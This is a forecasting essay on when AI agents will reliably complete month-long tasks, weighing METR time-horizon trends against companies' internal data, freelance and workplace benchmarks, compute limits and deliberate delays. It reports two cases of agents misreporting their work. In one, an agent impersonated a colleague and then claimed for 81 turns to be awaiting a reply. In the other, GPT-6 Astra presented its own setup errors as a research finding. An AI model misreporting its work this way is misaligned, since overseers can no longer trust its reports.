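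Epoch AI cautions that several changes happened within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it isn't certain that reasoning caused the acceleration. It also isn't certain that progress shifted from one steady rate to another, because several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well.

A second method as important as reasoning would bring the crossing date forward. If it gave a single jump worth one doubling, the date would come 3.6 months earlier. If it doubled the rate of growth at the start of 2027, the crossing would come around July 2027. But the trend since 2023 already includes the gains from reasoning models, so a forecast based on it assumes some further discoveries. Only unusually large or frequent ones would make the crossing come earlier than that forecast.

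The Mythos jump may have been one of these. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the models available at the time gave no significant help. Anthropic won't publish the details, and the analysis suggests that more training compute probably also contributed. If Anthropic is right, part of the recent speed-up came from ordinary research, and similar gains could happen again or stop regardless of how well AI does research.

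### Projects with precise specifications

Agents have already completed some projects that would take a person weeks or months. In March 2026, Cotra listed a web browser, a compiler for the C programming language (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and a port of the giant game SimCity. The results weren't perfect, but they were far better than you would expect from the agents' measured horizons. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours at the time, but Cotra thought agents' 50% horizon on extremely well-specified software tasks was already more than 100 hours.

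Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and that the factor could plausibly be well above 100. Its author had expected a factor of about four.

Easy checking helps because it lets an agent find its own mistakes. An agent writing a new compiler can test it on programs whose correct output is already known and fix each failure before going on. Mistakes then don't build up over a long project as they do in the half-life model. With a precise specification, the agent also doesn't have to work out what the customer wants. Tasks that software can score are easy to use for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice on them.

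A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings. If it also applied to the 80% horizon of GPT-6 Astra, eight hours on METR's tasks would become 160 hours on easily checked software, just short of a work-month. Nobody has measured the 80% horizon on such software, and failures rare enough to leave the 50% horizon long could still shorten the 80% one. But models could reach the threshold for this kind of project in late 2026.

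That early date applies only where someone has already specified exactly what the software should do. The Redwood Research post puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at one-third to one-half of the horizon on METR's suite. At 3.6 months per doubling, that difference would delay reaching the threshold by about four to six months.

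## Reasons the date could come later

The January 2028 date depends on another 4.4 doublings at 3.6 months each. Growth that fast may have come from a change in training that companies can make only once. Chips, money or suitable training tasks could also run short, and the companies or their governments could choose to slow down.

### A gain that happens once

AI companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks that software can check, mostly in coding and maths, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning once used a small share of the computing power, but companies expanded it much faster than pretraining in roughly the period when the doubling time fell.

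An expansion like that has to end. Suppose a company spends 1% as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and its pretraining computing power triples every year. For reinforcement learning to catch up within two years, its computing power has to grow 30-fold a year. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power, or threefold a year. If the expansion caused the fast growth in time horizons, the doubling time should then return to about seven months, though time horizons would remain longer than they would have been without the expansion.

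A comment in a 2025 online discussion of METR's trend put dates on this argument. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5, so it would move the older trend forward by less than a year in total. Further progress would depend on larger data centres. One-gigawatt sites for a single AI company were due in 2026, and five-gigawatt sites would have to follow by 2028 to stay on trend. The commenter saw too few plans for the larger sites and guessed that they would arrive between 2029 and 2031. The best models of 2030 to 2032 would then be about as good as the older trend predicted for 2030, able to do tasks longer than a month at 50% reliability but not month-long tasks at 80%.

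In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* similarly forecast, as a best guess, that reinforcement learning could probably not keep expanding quickly for much more than a year, and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at double speed would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the usual speed, a gain equal to two years of ordinary progress.

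The slowdown had not appeared by September 2026. GPT-5.2 had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours in December 2025. The best models would have reached about 14 hours by September with a seven-month doubling time, and about 33 hours with a 3.6-month one. GPT-6 Astra probably reached about 40. METR's change of task suite may explain part of the rise, but it would have to have inflated the horizon almost threefold for growth to have returned to the old seven-month doubling time. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November is weaker evidence against a slowdown, because a rate fitted to years of models would barely change if growth had slowed only in the last few months.

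The 2025 comment has held up less well. Extending the older trend from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes gives an hour and a half in September 2026, but the best estimate for GPT-6 Astra is eight hours.

One reason may be that the gains did not come only from reinforcement learning. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast review of the evidence recorded that July, Wiblin attributes the jump at Claude Mythos to a new pretraining run. But *METR Time Horizons* allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so its forecast could still prove right.

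Longer thinking is another gain that companies can't repeat forever. A model often does better if it generates more text before it answers, but the company pays for that text every time someone uses the model. In January 2026, Wiblin suggested that longer thinking accounted for more than half of the progress in 2025, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it might replace. Wiblin largely dropped the argument after Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer. At that rate, a company could let a model think roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. That would be a one-off gain, and probably a modest one, because each extra amount of thinking helps less than the last.

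### Chips, power and money

The commenter who expected five-gigawatt sites to come late estimated that each would cost about $200 billion, with $140 billion going to computing equipment and $60 billion to buildings, cooling and power infrastructure. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion for 2026, so one such site would take a third of a year's spending. The industry can afford that, but it would be much harder for one AI company, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for annualised revenue of just over $200 billion by the end of the year.

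Spending can't keep pace with the trend for long. The cost of a given amount of computing power has typically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, tripling the amount bought each year means spending 2.1 times as much each year. Starting from $600 billion in 2026, spending would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2028 and almost $12 trillion in 2030. This calculation is rough, but it shows why *METR Time Horizons* expected the expansion to last only a few more years.

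In 2026 these limits were visible but had not stopped the growth. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand was outrunning supply. Yet the total computing power available was still tripling every year. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models also rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, which gave investors reason to keep paying.

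The supply of chips may be a firmer limit than money. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. AI computing has grown much faster, partly by taking production away from phones, computers and games. By about 2030, AI will be using a huge share of all the chips and memory produced, leaving little more to divert.

Until 2024, computing power for training and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year. If they still grew at the same rate, and computing power only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 12 months. But horizons have grown much faster than computing power since 2024, so the two are now less closely linked. A limit that arrives in 2030 would also be too late to affect most forecasts. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after GPT-6 Astra, it would cross the threshold in April 2029.

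### Training on tasks that take a month

Models improve fastest at work with frequent, automatic feedback. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a new research direction has both problems, and month-long tasks tend to have them too, even in software.

The price of an attempt is the smallest difficulty. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour and an AI attempt costs 3% as much as the person's work, one attempt at a month-long task costs about $500. Eight attempts at each of a thousand such tasks would cost $4 million, which a leading company can easily afford. But if software scores only the finished product, each $500 attempt produces a single pass-or-fail result, while the same money spent on hour-long tasks would produce 167 results.

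Waiting for results may be a bigger obstacle to training on long tasks. An agent that works five times as fast as a person needs 33 hours for a month-long task, so 100 rounds of training, each building on the last, would take four and a half months. The same number of rounds with hour-long tasks would take 20 hours.

The company also needs the tasks themselves, probably thousands, each with an automatic check that the model can't cheat. METR, which needs far fewer, had trouble finding people to time even its day-long tasks. One new test, AA-Briefcase, does contain about a month of work per task in fields such as product management. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's Fable, the leading model on it, completed everything in a task only around 3% of the time.

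Companies can get around some of these problems by scoring intermediate stages, or by relying on skills from shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how well skills carry over from checkable tasks to other work. On task length alone, though, the past trend is encouraging. The 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, even though feedback was getting slower and attempts more expensive. The 80% horizon still has to grow 21-fold to reach one month.

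### How agents fail over long runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success falls as the number of steps grows, using nine models and 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task. In the kind most like an agent's work, the model has to follow a hidden chain of links, and it can't plan the route because it learns the next link only by inspecting the current one. The table gives the success rates of five of the models.

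| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Seven of the nine models scored 100% at two steps, but none scored above 33% at 16. Mittal found that a constant chance of failure at each step usually described the decline better than the other simple curves tried. But the scores of several models in the table fell faster than a constant risk would produce. Qwen scored 87% at eight steps, so a constant risk would have given it 76% at 16, but it scored 13%. On the longer runs of the other three kinds of task, accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and a model that had made one mistake rarely recovered.

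Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls as METR's tasks get longer, but the mix of easy and hard tasks in METR's suite could explain the difference. Mittal's chains differ mainly in length, so they are better evidence of how the risk changes within a run.

The decline apparently came from the number of steps, not the amount of text the model had to keep track of. When Mittal shortened the history that models could see, their performance declined faster. The amount of text in a month of work may not be a great obstacle either. A person might read or think roughly 40,000 tokens a day, or 1.2 million a month, which is close to what some models could already take in at once in 2025.

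The results say little about the crossing date, however. The models are small or old, and a person could probably follow 16 links in a few minutes. (Mittal's projections to 100 steps are also best ignored. They give 24% success, but the stated reliability of 61% per step would give practically zero.)

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked instead at where runs go wrong. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, from six systems in which several AI agents work together, and trace each failure to its origin. The typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

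In one example run from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. This figure makes agents look worse than they are, because the sample includes only failed runs and so leaves out agents that caught their mistakes and finished the job. Claude's readings could also be wrong, though in 37 of the 88 runs where human reviewers had marked a decisive step, Claude placed the error's origin earlier, as one would expect if reviewers notice an error only after it has started to do damage.

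Wang and colleagues also explain why the number of steps can't substitute for human completion time. An agent that keeps failing can turn a 20-step job into an 80-step one, so a long run often means the agent is struggling. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions over 22 minutes and changed only two things outside itself. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens but consist of simple decisions. Human completion time measures how demanding the work is, and METR's horizons already include any decline in performance over long runs, for tasks of up to about 30 hours. That decline would delay the crossing only if it gets worse between 30 and 167 hours. It could shrink if agents learn to use the contrary evidence they already see.

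### The case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Many of Erdil's colleagues at Epoch AI expected it sooner.

Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue, since no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. Erdil scaled this up to the world, allowed for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got roughly $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but growth fell by a factor of ten after the dotcom crash. In Erdil's preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

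The essay also argued that research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so adding AI researchers alone couldn't speed it up much. Erdil expected AI to lose its cost advantage as it took on longer and messier work. On this view, AI will do all remote work only once its total computing power exceeds that of all human brains, which would take about 20 years if chip prices keep falling as they have and the world spends $10 trillion a year.

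Later evidence has gone against several of these expectations. Erdil wrote that AI revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT and might fall by 2030, but rents for old chips have gone up. Redwood Research found no rise in the cost of AI relative to people. Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. That is still a long way off, but METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A doubling is still far from the tenfold speed-up that Erdil gave a 10% chance.

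The doubts about messy work have held up better. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. But fully automating remote work is much harder than completing month-long software tasks, so Erdil could be right about remote work even if models can complete those tasks in 2028.

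### Deliberate delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

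Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect on overall progress, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues while pretraining is on hold. Anthropic could therefore lose its lead over a rival with hardly any change in when the best model from any company reaches the one-month threshold.

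Outsiders can't tell how much of a pause Anthropic's declared six-week halt to pretraining is. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

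Waiting periods would cause longer delays. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If that minimum applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

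Much longer delays would require government action. Lifland wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" but supports slowing down. Forecasters usually leave out a deliberate slowdown because trend lines can't predict one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they moved their forecast for fully automated AI research to 2027.

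If companies paused releases but kept improving their models in-house, the crossing date for public models would be delayed by the full length of the pause.

### What a slowdown would do to the date

If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until September 2027, it would grow from eight hours to about 80, one doubling short of a month. If growth then slowed and the last doubling took seven months, models would reach one month in April 2028, less than four months later than with no slowdown.

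The table repeats the calculation for the range of distances that the evidence allows. The 12-month column uses the rate we would expect if computing power only doubled each year and its past relationship with horizons continued.

| Doublings left in September 2026 | No slowdown | 7 months per doubling after a year | 12 months per doubling after a year | 7 months per doubling from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
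| 2 | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4.4 | January 2028 | April 2028 | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| 6 | July 2028 | April 2029 | May 2030 | March 2030 |

Growth could also slow gradually. If the horizon followed Erdil's curve for revenue, with the growth rate falling by 30% at each doubling, the 4.4 doublings would take 32 months and end in May 2029. If the doubling time instead rose immediately to more than about nine months, the horizon, from the same starting point, would not reach one month until the 2030s. At 12 months per doubling, it would get there in early 2031. If the horizon stopped doubling and gained a fixed eight hours every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in September 2032.

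## How benchmark tasks compare with real work

The crossing dates given so far are for tasks like METR's. The 80% horizon in late 2026 appears to be around ten minutes on the work that OpenAI and Google employees hand to AI agents, compared with an estimated eight hours on METR's tasks. Part of the difference may be that the two figures are based on different people's working time. But models also do much worse on freelance projects and office work than their METR horizons suggest.

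### What METR's tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR designs them so that someone can start with only the written instructions and a program can check the result. It points out that jobs are rarely like this. Employees deal with other people, rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and often aim for results that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

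The need for automatic scoring also limits which tasks get into a benchmark. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried problems and thinks it distorts benchmarks even in computer science.

In METR's 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They listed 16 features that make real tasks "messy", such as an unfamiliar situation, a resource that can run out, or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each task one point for each feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

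Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the models' average success rate by about eight percentage points. On a curve with METR's typical slope, making a task 1.7 times as long would have the same effect, lowering the success rate from 80% to 72%.

Models improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. If that holds for real work, messiness delays when models reach the threshold but doesn't prevent them from reaching it. The study included no task as messy as writing a research paper, so its results don't show whether the pattern holds for such work.

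### When people check the work

Code can pass automatic tests and still fall short of what a project's maintainers require. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project without changes. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, roughly a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

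Maintainers were less critical of code written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that they rejected half of the code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no model could succeed more than 50% of the time by their standard, so no model would have an 80% horizon. The results predate the models of late 2026, which probably do better. Still, the definition of success matters more at 80% reliability than at 50%, because a few extra rejections can account for most of the failures that 80% reliability allows.

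### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields. The best models had 50% horizons of roughly one to three hours in mathematics, science questions and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

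A 40- to 100-fold increase takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months per doubling. So even if every field improved at the same pace, some would reach month-long tasks about two years after software did.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated after reasoning models arrived, but the three measures that showed this mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A doubling time of 3.6 months for software is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at legal work, for example.

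### The companies' own tasks

The most direct evidence on real work comes from two AI companies. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to do and easier to check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

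Naam used these data to estimate how far benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Google's data came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document describing that model. Naam estimates that the best model from any company on 1 September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal tasks, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about nine minutes.

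In a fairer comparison, limited to the models that each company's data cover, Naam finds that the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the curve in the original AI 2027 scenario are higher, at 111 and 114.

These gaps are much larger than the two- to threefold one that Redwood Research estimated.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) was more optimistic. It announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can finish some three-day tasks with a clear goal and still fail more than half of the three-hour tasks that employees happen to give it.

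OpenAI's figures also suggest that success rates fall more slowly with task length in real work than on METR's tasks. A logistic curve through success rates of 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours has a slope β of about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for METR's data. The curve's 50% horizon is a little over two hours, which is 11 times its 80% horizon instead of the usual five. The gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore larger at 80% reliability than at 50%. For GPT-6 Astra, whose horizons on METR's tasks are probably about 40 hours at 50% and eight at 80%, the gap would be about 18-fold at 50% and 40-fold at 80%.

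### Is the comparison fair?

Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the essay first answers the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The eight-hour estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough, but it doesn't use ECI and gives a gap of similar size.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best models can do. Anthropic's public models were not far ahead in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on ECI with GPT-6 Astra, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's internal models might have a larger lead, but Naam complains that the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

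Human completion times are probably a bigger problem. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who know the code and remember recent experiments, the same task would be rated much shorter than if METR had timed newcomers on it. On METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A correction that large would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. The true correction is probably smaller, since the contractor-maintainer difference comes from only four issues.

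Naam also lists impossible tasks among the objections. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, or for an experiment that depends on missing data. A few such requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of eight hours on feasible tasks, with METR's typical slope. The table shows its measured horizon if some tasks at every length are impossible.

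| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours |
| 15% | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | none |

So a 19% share of impossible tasks could explain nearly all of the gap at 80% reliability, but not OpenAI's other result. A model with that eight-hour horizon should complete about 90% of feasible three-hour tasks, or 73% of all three-hour tasks if 19% are impossible. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in that range. Impossible tasks would have to be much more common among the longer requests to explain the whole difference.

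The companies' horizons also fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks are about equally hard for AI. If the companies' tasks behave the same way, a small rise in success rates could lift OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 almost at once. That would remove 1.3 of the five doublings in a 33-fold gap.

Research is messy enough that a large gap would not be surprising. If each point of messiness lowers the success rate by eight percentage points, a 33-fold gap corresponds to seven to nine extra points of messiness. Added to the average of 3.2 for METR's tasks, that gives a score of 10 to 12, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues gave for writing a research paper. This calculation extrapolates beyond the data, but it suggests that messiness could be enough to explain the gap.

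Some of the 33-fold gap probably comes from using experienced employees' hours and including tasks that nobody could complete. But the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is too low for those two factors to explain the whole gap.

### Tests of judgment

METR's November suite includes some tasks that call for judgment about AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

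Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This bar is presumably lower than the level at which a model would be useful to METR. The ratings have no units, so forecasters can't extrapolate from them to a date. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

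METR had already used tests like these in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. One required an agent to do open-ended research and write a report, and another tested conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR relied mainly on other evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks that they do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and reviewers judged the results by the standards for human employees.

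*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to AI only if it met all of them, and would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious errors of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

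It is hard to tell from a score of 65% how close AI is to automating the work. The missing 35% may be the most difficult part, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. The test also excludes at least one success, a simple chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed whenever AI masters them, the test will always show that AI can't yet do the remaining work.

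### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A project counts as a success only if reviewers judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Nearly half of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and over a third involved incomplete or malformed files.

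Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours. If the projects were like METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours would predict success on about three quarters of them. A success rate of 21% at that length corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. This 16-fold gap is close to the 18-fold gap from OpenAI's internal tasks. It may be due to the stricter standard or to the many projects in fields such as design and video. It can't be due to human times coming from people who already knew the project, because freelancers are usually new to a client's work.

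On a curve with METR's typical slope, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over 12 months equals 5.5 doublings of the time horizon, or one every two and a quarter months. A much steeper curve, with β = 1, would still give a doubling time of less than four months. On this evidence, AI performance on paid freelance work is well behind its performance on METR's tasks but is improving at least as fast.

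### Text-based tasks across the economy

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by MIT FutureTech, used a more lenient standard. The researchers took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and had people who do those jobs rate AI's attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it was at least barely good enough to use.

By that standard, models succeeded on about 50% of three-to-four-hour tasks in spring 2024 and about 65% in summer 2025. If the trend continues, they will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. The researchers expect near-perfect success, or a similar success rate at higher quality, to take several more years.

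In 2024 the lenient standard gave a horizon of three to four hours, about 40 times GPT-4o's 50% horizon of about five minutes on METR's software tasks. But success under the lenient standard then rose more slowly than on METR's tasks. At the rate since 2024, models would reach 80% success on tasks of three to four hours under the lenient standard in early 2027, about a year after Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's tasks.

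The MIT researchers also found that success depended only weakly on how long a task takes. The 2029 projection is an average over tasks that mostly take hours, so models could reach it without having an 80% horizon of one month.

The table compares the standards of success that these tests use.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A program's score passes a threshold | 80% on tasks of about 8 hours (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) |
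| Review of SWE-bench solutions | A maintainer would accept the code | Half of the solutions that had passed the tests |
| Epoch AI's staff work | The result meets every standard for an employee | No tasks; the best models met 65% of the standards |
| Remote Labor Index | The work is at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% of projects |
| MIT's text-based tasks | A worker in that job finds the result just good enough | About 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours in 2025 |

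### The dispute over METR's graph

According to Transformer, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Against the METR graph* objects to the conclusion people draw from METR's graph, that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The results above support that objection for now, because a model that completes most day-long software tasks still can't do a day of Epoch AI's work to an employee's standard.

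*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less. If scores only rank models, they can't show how fast AI is progressing or whether progress is speeding up.

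Measuring tasks in human time only partly solves this problem, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. But the objection weakens the forecast date more than the threshold, because someone could observe that a model completes 80% of month-long projects without assuming that every doubling in task length was an equal step.

In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa answered critics by saying that much of the criticism was a valid response to people who had misread the graph. He accepted that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude and that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. He also couldn't explain a result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of real freelance software jobs. A job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

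Kwa still defended the study's main result. The study aimed to estimate the long-run growth rate and when the trend would reach one month, and he thought it had done that well. He considered the exact horizon of any particular model less important. This is a good defence of the trend on software tasks, but it applies to real work only if the gap between performance on benchmark tasks and on real work stays about the same size. The companies' internal data are the main evidence that it might not.

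### How the gap changes the date

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, they reach any given length 18 months later at 3.6 months per doubling, or 35 months later at seven. Adding 18 months to the January 2028 crossing date gives July 2029. Using Google's factor of 41 instead adds about another month.

The table starts from the companies' own 80% horizons on 1 September 2026 and shows when they would reach one month at different growth rates. A 12-minute horizon would have to double 9.7 times to reach one work-month, and a nine-minute horizon 10.1 times.

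| Doubling time on internal work | From OpenAI's 12 minutes | From Google's 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2029 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2032 | July 2032 |
| 12 months | May 2036 | October 2036 |

The growth rate matters much more for internal work than for METR's tasks because so many doublings are left. If the time horizon doubles every seven months on internal work but every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, the delay is more than four years.

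Naam argues that time horizons really are growing more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. This is the best evidence for a long delay, but it covers only four months, and the tasks may have become harder. OpenAI's September report says agents are handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If employees delegate harder three-hour tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

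OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, its September model, lists scores on three sets of internal tasks for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing in June.

| Internal tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 0.2 |
| Data science | 30.5% | 40.9% | 0.8 |
| Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 1.4 |

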